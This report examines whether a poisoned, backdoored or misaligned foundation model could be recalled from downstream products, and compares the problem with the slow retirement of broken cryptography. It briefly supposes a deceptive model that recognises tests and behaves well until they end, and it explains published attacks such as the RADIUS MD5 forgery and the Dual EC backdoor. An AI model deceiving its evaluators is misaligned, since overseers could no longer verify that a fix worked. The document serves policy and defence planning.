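# Could a compromised or misaligned foundation model be recalled from downstream products?

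## What it means to recall a model

Recalling an AI model means removing it from the products that already use it. Suppose a small firm sells forty hospitals a program that drafts discharge letters from patients' notes. The firm rents the model from an AI company, sends each set of notes to that company's servers and gets back a draft. The AI company then tells its customers that the model occasionally changes the dose of a drug and that nobody yet knows why. The firm can switch the program off, keep it running with extra checks or move to another model. Every other firm that rents the same model faces the same choice.

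The rented model is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many products. It is stored as files of weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to an input. The AI company, the model's provider, keeps those files to itself and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The letter-drafting program is a downstream product, an application or service that depends on a foundation model, directly or through a supplier. The chain of suppliers can be long, and a hospital may have bought the program as part of a larger records system without knowing that the AI company exists.

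A fault in a foundation model is so awkward because downstream products share that one component. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model that supports a single application, where the damage stays local, with one used for an organisation's customer service, software development and decision support, where a failure can spread to all three.

### Recall and its neighbours

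Most actions a provider can take against a faulty model fall short of a recall. It can withdraw the model from sale, which ends new supply but changes nothing for the forty hospitals. It can deprecate the model, which means announcing that customers should no longer use it, usually with a date attached, but the announcement itself doesn't stop the model from running. In a shutdown, the provider stops serving the model and requests to it fail. This achieves a recall if every product reaches the model through that provider's servers. In practice, people use the two words interchangeably. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), for example, uses "recalling" for the company's June shut-off of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

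Two other remedies keep the product running. Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. Patching means changing the model, or the software around it, so that the fault no longer does harm. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of measures between a patch and a full shutdown for providers that control access to their models. A provider can block particular users, cap the number of requests, disable a feature or forbid a type of use. A ban on medical uses alone would amount to a shutdown for the letter-drafting firm but would not affect a firm that uses the same model to write advertisements.

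Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, recall means any measure "aiming to" return an AI system that deployers already have to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, here the hospital. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". A 2026 amendment to the Act did not change either definition.

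Both definitions concern AI systems, and the Act separately defines a "general-purpose AI model" as something that others can integrate into systems. Under the Act, the letter-drafting program is the system, and the firm that sells it is a "downstream provider". If the firm replaced the faulty model with a sound one overnight, it would remove the model without taking the program away from any hospital. The word "aiming" also means that a measure counts as a recall because of its purpose, so the definition sets no standard for how much of the faulty product must actually be removed. The later discussion of legal powers covers what EU authorities can order under these definitions. From here on, "recall" refers to recall of the model, and "provider" to the company that supplies it.

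### Compromised and misaligned models

A model is compromised if an attacker has tampered with its training data, its finished weights or the add-on files distributed with them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort such attacks by the stage at which they enter. An attacker who slips documents into the training data can poison the model, so that it learns behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoor is a type of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input.

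A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, even though no attacker has tampered with it. This can happen because the training rewarded something slightly different from the goal, or because the intended behaviour did not carry over to situations outside the training. Either an attack or misalignment could have caused the altered doses in the hospital letters, and the errors would look the same to staff on the ward.

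The remedy depends partly on the cause. If someone tampered with the weights after training, a clean copy probably exists, and rolling back to it fixes the problem. If the original training data were poisoned, every version trained on them is suspect. If the model is misaligned, there may be no clean version. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this, since their full market removal can include earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

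Some faults can be fixed without removing the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a case from 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude it was using refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's purposes, and the court found nothing in the record suggesting that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome.

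A filter may be enough when the harm has a recognisable form and all the model's output passes through the filter. The hospital firm could compare each dose in a draft with the dose in the patient's record and hold back any letter where they differ. That check would work whatever caused the fault, as long as only the doses were wrong. Filters that look for forbidden wording are much weaker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such filtering fragile because an attacker can change the script, spacing or language and keep the meaning.

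Retraining the model to behave better is a deeper patch, but still an uncertain one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. Customers can also undo this training by accident. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on as few as ten examples weakened its safety training, at a cost of under 20 US cents. Some of the examples were harmless.

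In the remaining cases, only replacing the model is enough. The clearest is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because nobody can write a filter for an unknown phrase, and tests that don't include the phrase won't detect the backdoor. A model that behaves deceptively poses a similar difficulty, since it might recognise a test and behave well until the test ends, a possibility that O'Brien and colleagues raise. In both cases the provider cannot show that a patch has worked. The third case is a product that makes decisions where one missed error could kill someone, which plausibly includes setting hospital doses. A patch that nearly always works may not be good enough for such a product.

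### Five routes from model to product

Who can stop a model depends on how it reached the product. The same letter-drafting firm could have obtained its model by any of five routes.

| Delivery route | Where the model runs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | The provider's own servers | The provider, for all customers at once |
| Cloud reseller | A cloud company's servers | The cloud company; the provider as far as their agreement allows |
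| Isolated installation | A closed network that the customer controls | The customer |
| Downloaded weights | Any machine that holds a copy | Each holder of a copy, separately |
| Derived model | Wherever its maker or a later user runs it | Whoever runs it |

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets its own end-of-life dates for the models it offers through its Bedrock service, and these may differ from the developer's published dates. A firm that buys through a reseller could therefore miss the date that applies to it if it watches only the developer's notices. Most models on Bedrock get six months' notice, and some get 45 days. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS follows OpenAI's own terms, including the exceptions for safety or compliance. These notice periods are for ordinary retirement, and an emergency withdrawal could well happen faster.

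Isolated installations are used mostly by governments and others with secrets to keep, and the provider can lose all control over them. In litigation between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The government's version of the model records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the recording mechanism cannot intervene. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on one of the company's court filings, Anthropic says it has no visibility, no technical means of control and no "kill switch". If such a model turned out to be faulty, the provider could only contact the operator.

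Open weights are model parameters published for download, which anyone can run and copy. The publisher can withdraw them from supply by deleting the download page, but this doesn't affect existing copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible and calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme, reasoning that nobody could enforce its restrictions on them.

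A derived model is one made from another model by fine-tuning it, merging it with a third, compressing it or training a new model on its outputs. If the maker did this on the provider's servers, the provider can usually still switch the derived model off. Otherwise it remains in use under its own name after the original is withdrawn, and it may have the same fault. Chen and colleagues report a 2022 finding that a fine-tuned model has roughly a 50% chance of inheriting adversarial and backdoor weaknesses from the original. That figure comes from older models and is a rough guide at best to current ones, but it does mean that nobody can assume fine-tuning has removed a fault, or that every derived model is faulty.

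### The four steps of a recall

1. Stop the model. On the API route this takes one decision by one company. On the others it takes the cooperation of a cloud company, a customer or an unknown number of strangers.
2. Find its dependants. The provider has a list of the customers who pay it, and the letter-drafting firm is on that list. The hospitals are not. O'Brien and colleagues note that the users of downstream applications are harder for a provider to identify than its own paying users.
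3. Replace it. The firm has to choose another model, adapt its program, test the drafts and persuade the hospitals that the letters are safe again.
4. Deal with the remaining copies: backups, isolated installations, downloads and derived models. For copies within the provider's reach this can go as far as deleting the files or physically destroying the hardware that holds them.

The order of these steps is not fixed. A provider worried about patients might identify its medical customers before it stops anything, so that they can switch to an older system or have staff take over. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the provider contacts safety-critical customers first for this reason. Responsibility also varies by step. Gekker and colleagues make providers responsible for revoking API access, rolling back to a version known to be safe, and retraining, and make the organisations that run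 AI products responsible for disabling affected applications. They add that existing incident response plans largely do not cover misalignment incidents or attacks on a model's integrity.

### Exposure and outage

A recall can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is exposure, the continued use of the faulty model after the decision to recall it. The other is an outage, a period when a product is broken because its model is gone and no replacement is in place.

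Suppose the decision to recall the model comes at noon on Monday and the letter-drafting firm needs until noon on Friday, 96 hours, to get another model working. If the provider shuts the model down at one o'clock on Monday, the hospitals have one hour of exposure and 95 hours of outage. If the firm instead runs a downloaded copy until the new model is ready, the hospitals have 96 hours of exposure and no outage. Let *S* be the time from the decision until the product stops using the faulty model, and *R* the time from the decision until a replacement works. As long as *S* is no longer than *R*, exposure is *S*, outage is *R* − *S*, and the two add up to *R*. A faster shutdown therefore reduces exposure but lengthens the outage by the same amount, and only a faster replacement reduces the total.

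Hours without the model matter more in some products than in others. Doctors can write discharge letters by hand for four days, and most would prefer that to a letter with a wrong dose. An outage might be more dangerous in a product that routes ambulances. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They also suspect that companies will grow less willing to pull a model as more products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for much to have been built on either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to limit disruption to downstream services as an unsolved problem.

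Cryptography has a long record of the opposite case, in which nobody could shut off a flawed component. Cryptographic primitives are basic building blocks such as ciphers, random number generators and hash functions (which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint). Programmers rarely write their own and instead take them from shared libraries, so the same primitive ends up in web browsers, payment terminals and door locks, much as one foundation model ends up in many products. When researchers break a primitive, all of those products have to change. But the primitive is a published method and each product carries its own copy, so no provider can disable it by shutting down a server. Standards bodies can deprecate it, but each product remains exposed until it switches to a replacement.

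This makes cryptography a poor guide to a model behind an API and a much better one to downloaded weights. It is a useful comparison because people have measured how its algorithms are retired. The attacks and deprecations have dates, and anyone can scan public websites each year to see which algorithms they still accept. Foundation models have been in products for only a few years, and an outsider often cannot tell which model a product uses. The comparison probably makes replacing a model look easier than it is, because a new hash function has an exact specification to meet, whereas the hospital firm still has to find out whether the letters are good after it connects its new model.

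## How long broken cryptographic algorithms stayed in use

Cryptographic algorithms usually fail gradually. Someone publishes a weakness that attackers can't yet exploit, other researchers improve the attack, and years later one of them demonstrates it on a real system. During this process, a standards body deprecates the algorithm. Software makers eventually turn it off by default in an update, but some owners turn it back on and others never install the update.

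The remaining use of an old algorithm is hard to measure because "use" can mean several things. Most encrypted web traffic runs over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the successor to SSL. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the algorithms it supports and the server picks one. A researcher can count the servers that would accept an old algorithm, the programs that offer it, or the connections that end up using it, and these counts can differ widely. In *Web Compatibility and TLS*, the developer avadacatavra (2016) scanned about 543,000 sites and found that 87% accepted triple DES, a cipher from the last century, but fewer than one in a thousand accepted only triple DES.

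*Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) has the best long record. It uses logs of 319.3 billion connections from universities and research networks, mostly in North America, between February 2012 and March 2018, and adds scans of the whole public internet from August 2015 onwards.

### MD5 and SHA-1

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint for a file. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and a hash function is safe for signatures only while nobody can find one.

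Signatures depend on this because they cover a file's fingerprint, not the file itself. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that contains the site's name and public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check identities, signs the certificate's fingerprint. Suppose an attacker prepares two certificates with the same fingerprint. One is an ordinary certificate for a website the attacker owns, and the other makes its holder a certificate authority. The attacker gets a real authority to sign the first, copies the signature onto the second, and can then issue certificates for any website, including a bank's. Browsers will accept them because the copied signature matches the second certificate's fingerprint.

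The two certificates have to contain different names, so the attacker needs a collision between files that start differently. Cryptographers call this a chosen-prefix collision. Given any two beginnings *P*₁ and *P*₂, the attacker computes two blocks of gibberish, *G*₁ and *G*₂, so that

MD5(*P*₁ ‖ *G*₁) = MD5(*P*₂ ‖ *G*₂),

where ‖ means that one string follows another. MD5 works through a file block by block, so the fingerprints stay equal if the same ending is added to both files.

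Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (Goldberg, Haller and colleagues) dates the first weakness to 1993, a full collision to 2004, and the first chosen-prefix collision to 2007. In work published in 2009, researchers used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for 28 hours to forge a certificate authority in the way just described. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, declared MD5 unacceptable for digital signatures in 2011, and browser and operating system makers stopped accepting MD5 certificates between then and 2014.

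Other uses of MD5 carried on. RADIUS is a protocol that routers, company networks and internet providers use to ask a central server whether to let somebody in. The server's answer includes an MD5 fingerprint of the answer followed by a secret that only the server and the device know. Goldberg and colleagues showed in 2024 how to turn a refusal into an acceptance without learning the secret:

1. The attacker, who can intercept messages between the device and the server, tries to log in with any wrong password.
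2. The attacker computes a chosen-prefix collision between the refusal the server is about to send and the acceptance the attacker wants.
3. The attacker hides the gibberish for the refusal in a field that the server has to copy into its answer.
4. The server sends back the refusal with a valid fingerprint. The attacker replaces it with the acceptance, which has the same fingerprint because the secret comes at the end of both.

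The computation took under five minutes on a cluster of mostly seven- to ten-year-old machines. By the time the paper appeared, 86 vendors had been notified that they might be affected. According to Goldberg and colleagues, all the RADIUS implementations they know of have since adopted a short-term fix, an additional check on each message.

The fix leaves MD5 in the RADIUS protocol. *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (DeKok, 2026), which would formally deprecate its use, was still a draft in July 2026, although the first warning about MD5 on the RADIUS mailing list dates from 1996. DeKok, who maintains the most widely used RADIUS software, expects the unencrypted version of the protocol to remain in widespread use for many years. Tenable's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-3596* lists US government advisories from 2026 about the same flaw in industrial control equipment.

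SHA-1 followed a similar path about a decade later. It became a US federal standard in 1995. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described a way to find collisions much faster than by trial and error, though it still required an impractical amount of computing power. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first collision in February 2017, creating two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A chosen-prefix collision followed in 2020. By then the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures. In December 2022 it announced that the remaining uses should end by 31 December 2030.

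### DES, triple DES and RC4

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became a US federal standard in 1977 with a visible weakness, a 56-bit key that allowed only about 72 quadrillion possible keys. That same year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005, and in 2009 Microsoft turned DES off by default in the login system of Windows 7.

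Triple DES applies DES three times with different keys, which makes it impractical to find the keys by trial and error. But it still encrypts in blocks of 64 bits, and after about 2³² blocks, or roughly 34 gigabytes, two encrypted blocks are likely to be identical. An eavesdropper who spots such a pair can work out the difference between the two original blocks, and can recover one of them if the other is known. Cryptographers had understood this limit for decades before an attack called Sweet32 used it in August 2016 to recover secrets from long web connections. Chrome and Firefox turned triple DES off in 2021, and NIST deprecated it and disallowed it for encryption after 2023.

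Triple DES was rarely used by the time of the Sweet32 attack, but it was still widely offered. Kotzias and colleagues found that it was used in 1.4% of connections in mid-2012 and 0.3% in 2018, yet the client still offered it in more than 69% of connections in 2018. They call it a "cipher of last resort", kept for servers that support nothing better. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026 the State of Crypto*, reported that the whole older family of encryption methods to which triple DES belongs had shrunk to a negligible share on popular sites.

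RC4 stretches a key into a long stream of bytes that should look random, and combines each byte of text with one byte of the stream. If the text byte is *P* and the stream byte is *K*, the encrypted byte is *C* = *P* ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ compares the two bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Each of the 256 possible values of *K* should be equally likely. In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the second byte of the stream is zero about once in 128 times, twice as often as it should be.

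Whenever *K* is zero, *C* equals *P*, so the character is sent unencrypted. An eavesdropper can't tell from a single message when this happens. But a browser may send the same login cookie to a site thousands or millions of times, often encrypting it afresh. If the eavesdropper lines up those messages, the true character appears at its position more often than any other value, so the eavesdropper can identify it by counting. From March 2013, researchers found and combined smaller biases at the positions where cookies and passwords appear, which made the attack work against TLS.

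In 2011, an attack called BEAST exposed a flaw in how TLS 1.0 used CBC, the main alternative to RC4, and security advice encouraged websites to switch to RC4. Kotzias and colleagues found that RC4 protected 60% of connections in August 2013. The IETF prohibited it in TLS in February 2015, the major browsers removed it in 2015 and 2016, and by March 2018 its share of connections was close to zero. Even then, 3.4% of the servers scanned, about 1.3 million machines, would choose RC4 if a browser offered it. One of them belonged to one of the largest Iranian banks, and it used a modern cipher when the researchers stopped offering RC4.

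RC4 lasted longest in company networks. Windows uses a login system called Kerberos, in which a user who wants to reach a service, such as a database, gets a ticket encrypted with a key derived from the service's password. Any user can request a ticket and guess passwords offline until one decrypts it. Tim Medin described this attack in 2014 and named it Kerberoasting. Guessing is faster with RC4 tickets because turning a password into a key takes one quick calculation, while the newer AES version deliberately requires thousands.

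Medin wrote in 2025 that he had expected the attack to last a year or two. But Schneier (2025) writes in *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4* that RC4 played a key role in the 2024 breach of the US hospital chain Ascension, and that the breach caused life-threatening disruption at 140 hospitals and exposed the records of 5.6 million patients. A well-chosen password would have prevented the attackers from guessing it, so RC4 was one of several causes.

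Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) announced the end of RC4 as a default 17 years after Windows Server 2008 introduced the AES alternative. Updates in January 2026 added warnings, and updates in April changed the default but let administrators restore RC4. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026), dated 14 July, announced the removal of that option. Administrators can still allow RC4 for particular accounts, and Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) explains how to do so for equipment that cannot work without it, but calls the result insecure.

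### SSL and the early versions of TLS

SSL 2 appeared in 1995, SSL 3 in 1996 and TLS 1.0 in 1999. The IETF prohibited SSL 2 in 2011. SSL 3 stayed in use until the POODLE attack, published in October 2014, which made a browser and a server fall back to SSL 3 and exposed parts of their traffic. The major browsers removed the fallback within a year, and the IETF deprecated SSL 3 in June 2015. TLS 1.1 corrected a flaw in TLS 1.0 in 2006, and the BEAST attack exploited that flaw in 2011. Browsers did not drop TLS 1.0 until 2020, and the IETF deprecated it in March 2021.

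Servers were slower to drop old protocols. Kotzias and colleagues found that more than 45% of servers still accepted SSL 3 in September 2015 and just under 25% in May 2018, though fewer than one connection in 10,000 used it. Later counts come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021) put SSL 3 at 7.2% of web servers and TLS 1.0 at just over 50% in the month the IETF deprecated TLS 1.0. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) reported that these shares had fallen to about 1.4% and 22% by the end of 2024. The most recent count, in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (Kopriva, 2025), found that slightly more than a million servers still accepted SSL 3 in December 2025, and about 145,000 accepted SSL 2, which was then 30 years old. Kopriva warns that such counts are not exact, and some of the machines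 are only home routers showing a settings page.

Popular sites now rarely use the old versions. When Helme crawled the million most popular sites in June 2026, only 106 connected over TLS 1.0. The crawler records the version that it and the site agree on, normally the newest that both support, so the figure leaves out sites that prefer TLS 1.3 but would still accept TLS 1.0. The choice of sites and the counting method both make Helme's figure much lower than Kopriva's.

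### Two ways of counting the years

How long a broken algorithm stayed in use depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The table gives two intervals for each algorithm, one from the first serious published weakness and one from the first practical attack. Both end when the main software makers turned the algorithm off by default, or when they plan to do so.

| Algorithm and setting | First serious weakness | Practical attack | Official deprecation | Off by default | Years from first weakness | Years from practical attack |
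|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 in web certificates | 1993 | 2009 | 2011 | 2011–2014 | 18–21 | 2–5 |
| MD5 in RADIUS | 1993 | 2024 | Draft in July 2026 | Not yet | 33 so far | 2 so far |
| SHA-1 in web certificates | 2005 | 2017 | 2011 | 2017 | 12 | 0 |
| SHA-1 in other US federal uses | 2005 | 2017 | 2022 | Due by end of 2030 | 25 | 13 |
| DES in Windows logins | 1977 | 1998 | 2005 | 2009 | 32 | 11 |
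| Triple DES in browsers | No single date | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | – | 5 |
| RC4 in browsers | 2001 | 2013 | 2015 | 2015–2016 | 14–15 | 2–3 |
| RC4 in Windows logins | 2001 | 2014 | 2025 | 2026 | 25 | 12 |
| SSL 3 in browsers | No single date | 2014 | 2015 | 2014–2015 | – | Up to 1 |
| TLS 1.0 in browsers | 2006 at the latest | 2011 | 2021 | 2020 | 14 | 9 |

Every completed removal took between 12 and 32 years from the first weakness, and between 0 and 12 years from a practical attack. Talks about slow migration often cite the larger numbers, but these include long periods when nobody could have exploited the flaw and it was reasonable to keep using the algorithm. The dates of practical attacks are also somewhat arbitrary, since a well-funded agency may have had one earlier and kept it secret.

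For a faulty foundation model, the shorter interval is probably the better guide, because a recall would normally follow evidence of harm or at least a demonstrated danger. Even that interval doesn't quite measure exposure, which starts with the decision to recall. For RC4 in Windows logins, about seven months passed between announcement and enforcement. Almost all of the other 11 years passed before Microsoft set the date.

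The intervals also leave out what happens after the default changes. Browsers had dropped SSL 3 by September 2015, but a million servers still accepted it ten years later.

### Why removal took so long

In some products the designer wrote the algorithm into the design and left no way to choose another. RADIUS specifies that the fingerprint on an answer is an MD5 hash, and the message has no field in which a device could ask for something else. Replacing MD5 therefore meant wrapping the whole protocol in TLS, which network administrators found much more work than leaving it alone. Windows had the opposite problem, with too many rules for choosing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Will Finally Kill Obsolete Cipher That Has Wreaked Decades of Havoc* quotes Steve Syfuhs, who runs Microsoft's Windows authentication team, as saying that the trouble lay in "how the algorithm is chosen", under rules built up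 over 20 years of code changes. (The later discussion of product design takes up cryptographic agility, the ability to change an algorithm without redesigning the system.)

Other algorithms stayed in use because older software and devices still needed them. If a browser drops a cipher and a bank's website stops working, the user may simply switch to another browser, so no browser maker wants to go first. Website owners likewise worry about losing visitors who have old browsers and phones. Kotzias and colleagues give the example of Android 2.3, which supported only TLS 1.0 and in 2018 still ran on about 0.3% of the devices connecting to Google's app store. With more than two billion Android devices in use, that's about six million phones.

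Many of the old systems at the other end of a connection cannot change. Manufacturers sell printers, light bulbs and payment terminals with TLS built in and then never update them. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay asked for new SHA-1 certificates after the industry had agreed to stop issuing them, because thousands of its card terminals supported nothing newer. Browser makers let a certificate authority issue a few. Kotzias and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in ordinary traffic. They told programs apart by the lists of algorithms each program sends, and found that 1,203 of these lists stayed unchanged for more than 1,200 days. Those lists accounted for almost 22% of the connections that could be examined this way, which suggests that a lot of software had gone more than three years without an update.

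Owners often don't know that they are using the old algorithm. In its 2025 announcement, more than a decade after Kerberoasting became public, Microsoft described new security log entries and two scripts for finding RC4, and asked anyone with a device that could not use AES to tell the company what it was. Microsoft cautions that even if an administrator sees no warnings in the logs, devices not running Windows may still stop working after the change, and says that it has limited visibility into the reasons. Finding a faulty model in a product raises the same question of inventory, which a later section covers.

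Finally, without an enforced deadline, the work can always be put off. In 2011 the IETF set requirements for making RADIUS able to change its algorithms. The TLS-based versions appeared as experimental documents in 2012 and 2014, and in July 2026 the document that would make them mandatory outside secure networks was still a draft. By contrast, the card industry's security standard, which any business that wants to process card payments has to follow, banned SSL in June 2016 and required at least TLS 1.1 from June 2018. Kotzias and colleagues list the standard among the drivers of change, although they think it was slow to tighten.

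### SHA-1 on the web and everywhere else

SHA-1 disappeared from web certificates in about three years. In 2014 most encrypted websites still had SHA-1 certificates. Microsoft had announced in November 2013 that certificate authorities should stop issuing them by January 2016 and that Windows would stop accepting them in January 2017. From late 2014, Google's Chrome browser marked a site as less secure if its SHA-1 certificate was due to expire in 2017 or later, so owners saw a warning well before their certificates stopped working.

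Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates to the public, with a few exceptions, at the start of 2016. Mozilla found that SHA-1's share of Firefox connections fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October. Chrome stopped accepting the certificates in January 2017, about a month before Google and CWI published their collision, and Firefox and Microsoft's browsers followed within months. Attackers therefore had almost no time to exploit the weakness, but only because the browser makers acted while it was still theoretical.

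In January 2016, Firefox started rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates, and some users lost access to encrypted sites altogether. They were behind security scanners or antivirus programs that intercept traffic and issue their own certificates, which still used SHA-1. Nobody had a list of the products that would break, and Mozilla had to reverse the change within days and try again later.

The web had unusual advantages. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and they could block a certificate at the moment of use, even if the site's owner objected. A limited number of authorities issue the certificates, and they need the browsers' trust to stay in business. Certificates also expire, so old ones leave circulation without anyone having to find them. Their lifetimes are getting shorter. Helme reports that 77% of the certificates on popular sites last 90 days, and that since March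 2026 new ones may not last longer than 200 days. If certificate authorities stopped using an algorithm today, most of the certificates that depend on it would expire within three months.

SHA-1 is also used in file-checking tools, login systems and security hardware that never contact a browser, and no equivalent gatekeeper can block it there. NIST can stop the federal government from buying cryptographic products that still use SHA-1 after 2030. This gives manufacturers who want federal customers a strong reason to change, and NIST gave them eight years to do it. It has no similar power over private buyers or equipment already installed.

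Downloaded weights also have no gatekeeper and don't expire, so their closer parallel is the slow decline of SHA-1 outside the web.

### Was the lingering use harmless?

A defender of the slow pace could reply that many of these uses never depended on the property that was broken. For example, finding collisions in MD5 doesn't help an attacker reverse a fingerprint. HMAC, which combines a hash with a secret key to show that nobody has altered a message, still appears to be safe when built on MD5. Goldberg and colleagues accept this, and their short-term fix for RADIUS uses HMAC-MD5.

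Measurements can look alarming for the same reason. Kotzias and colleagues found 42.3 million unencrypted connections in early 2018, and traced 99.99% of them to scientific computing networks that used TLS only to check who was at each end, because the data did not need to be secret. Similarly, a server that accepts SSL 3 will never use it if only modern browsers connect to it.

The defence fails when somebody finds a new way to exploit the broken algorithm. A 2023 draft of the RADIUS deprecation document praised the protocol's design because no attack on its MD5 signatures had yet done better than trial and error. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues published such an attack. They argue that a lack of known attacks on an MD5-based protocol is more likely to mean that few people have looked for them than that the protocol is secure.

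Unused options have also caused trouble. Until about 2000, US export rules limited the strength of cryptography sold abroad, and programs kept the weakened versions long after the rules were relaxed. In 2012, clients still offered them in 28% of connections. In 2015, two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, made modern software fall back to them. In Windows, Kerberoasting exploited the fast method of turning passwords into keys that came with the RC4 option, not RC4's biased output. An administrator who had correctly judged the bias to be irrelevant would still have been exposed.

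Much of the lingering use was therefore probably harmless, but often nobody could tell in advance which part. That weakens the case for treating the survival figures as a count of vulnerable systems. It equally weakens the case for leaving a component in place because its known fault doesn't seem to matter in a particular product. Whether a fault matters is even harder to judge for a foundation model, which has no exact specification.

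### The post-quantum timetable

The next replacement is already under way, and this time the deadline comes before any practical attack. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which browsers and servers use to agree on a secret key and check each other's signatures. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later, so replacing key agreement is more urgent than replacing signatures.

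The move to post-quantum methods has been quick. *Mind the Gap* (2026) scanned the same 684,494 domains three times and found that the share choosing a post-quantum method by default rose from 31% in July 2025 to 47% in November and 49% in March 2026. Helme found such a method on 44% of the popular sites that responded in June 2026. He attributes this to Cloudflare and Google, which handle traffic for a large part of the web and turned it on for their customers, while most site owners did nothing. That explanation would fit the jump and then near standstill in *Mind the Gap*, since the remaining sites would have to make the change themselves.

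Signatures have barely started. Practically every encrypted site in Helme's crawl still proved its identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve key. The official timetables cover both jobs:

- **United States.** NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would deprecate the weaker versions of the old methods after 2030, including 2,048-bit RSA keys, and disallow RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography for these purposes after 2035. Helme counted 263,394 popular sites with RSA keys of that size in June 2026.
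- **United Kingdom.** The National Cyber Security Centre's guidance of March 2025 asks organisations to find the systems that need changing by 2028, complete the most important migrations by 2031 and finish by 2035.
- **European Union.** The member states' roadmap of June 2025 calls for national work to begin by the end of 2026, for high-risk uses to be protected by the end of 2030, and for as many other systems as feasible to follow by 2035.

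## What happened when cryptography was sabotaged or defective

The post-quantum timetables give organisations years to replace algorithms that still work, but a compromised foundation model would have been faulty from the first day of use, and customers might all learn of it at the same time. Cryptography has had three well-documented faults of this kind. The US National Security Agency (NSA) appears to have designed a random number generator, Dual EC, so that the agency could predict its output. A mistaken edit to Debian Linux made two years' worth of secret keys guessable. A bug called Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read parts of the memory of many popular web servers.

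### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption needs numbers that an attacker can't guess. A random number generator produces a long sequence of numbers from a small secret called its state. Programs use some of these numbers as secret keys and send others openly, for instance to label a connection. Someone who sees the open numbers should not be able to work out the secret ones.

Dual EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is quick and gives another point, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the two points to the number. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the state is *s*, then

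output = *x*(*sQ*) and next state = *x*(*sP*),

where *x* means the first coordinate of a point. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can see one output, reconstruct the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

The first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state, and from it the attacker can calculate every later number. The generator withholds two bytes of each output, but the attacker needs to try only about 65,000 possibilities to recover them. The method requires *d*, and whoever picks the points can choose *d* first and use it to calculate one point from the other. Nobody else can tell from the points whether this was done.

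*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the generator became a standard despite known problems. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project where *Q* came from. The colleague replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating it openly. NIST published the standard in June 2006, after two papers that spring had shown that the output was not properly random.

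In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned a conference about what someone who knew *d* could do. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised *Wired* readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

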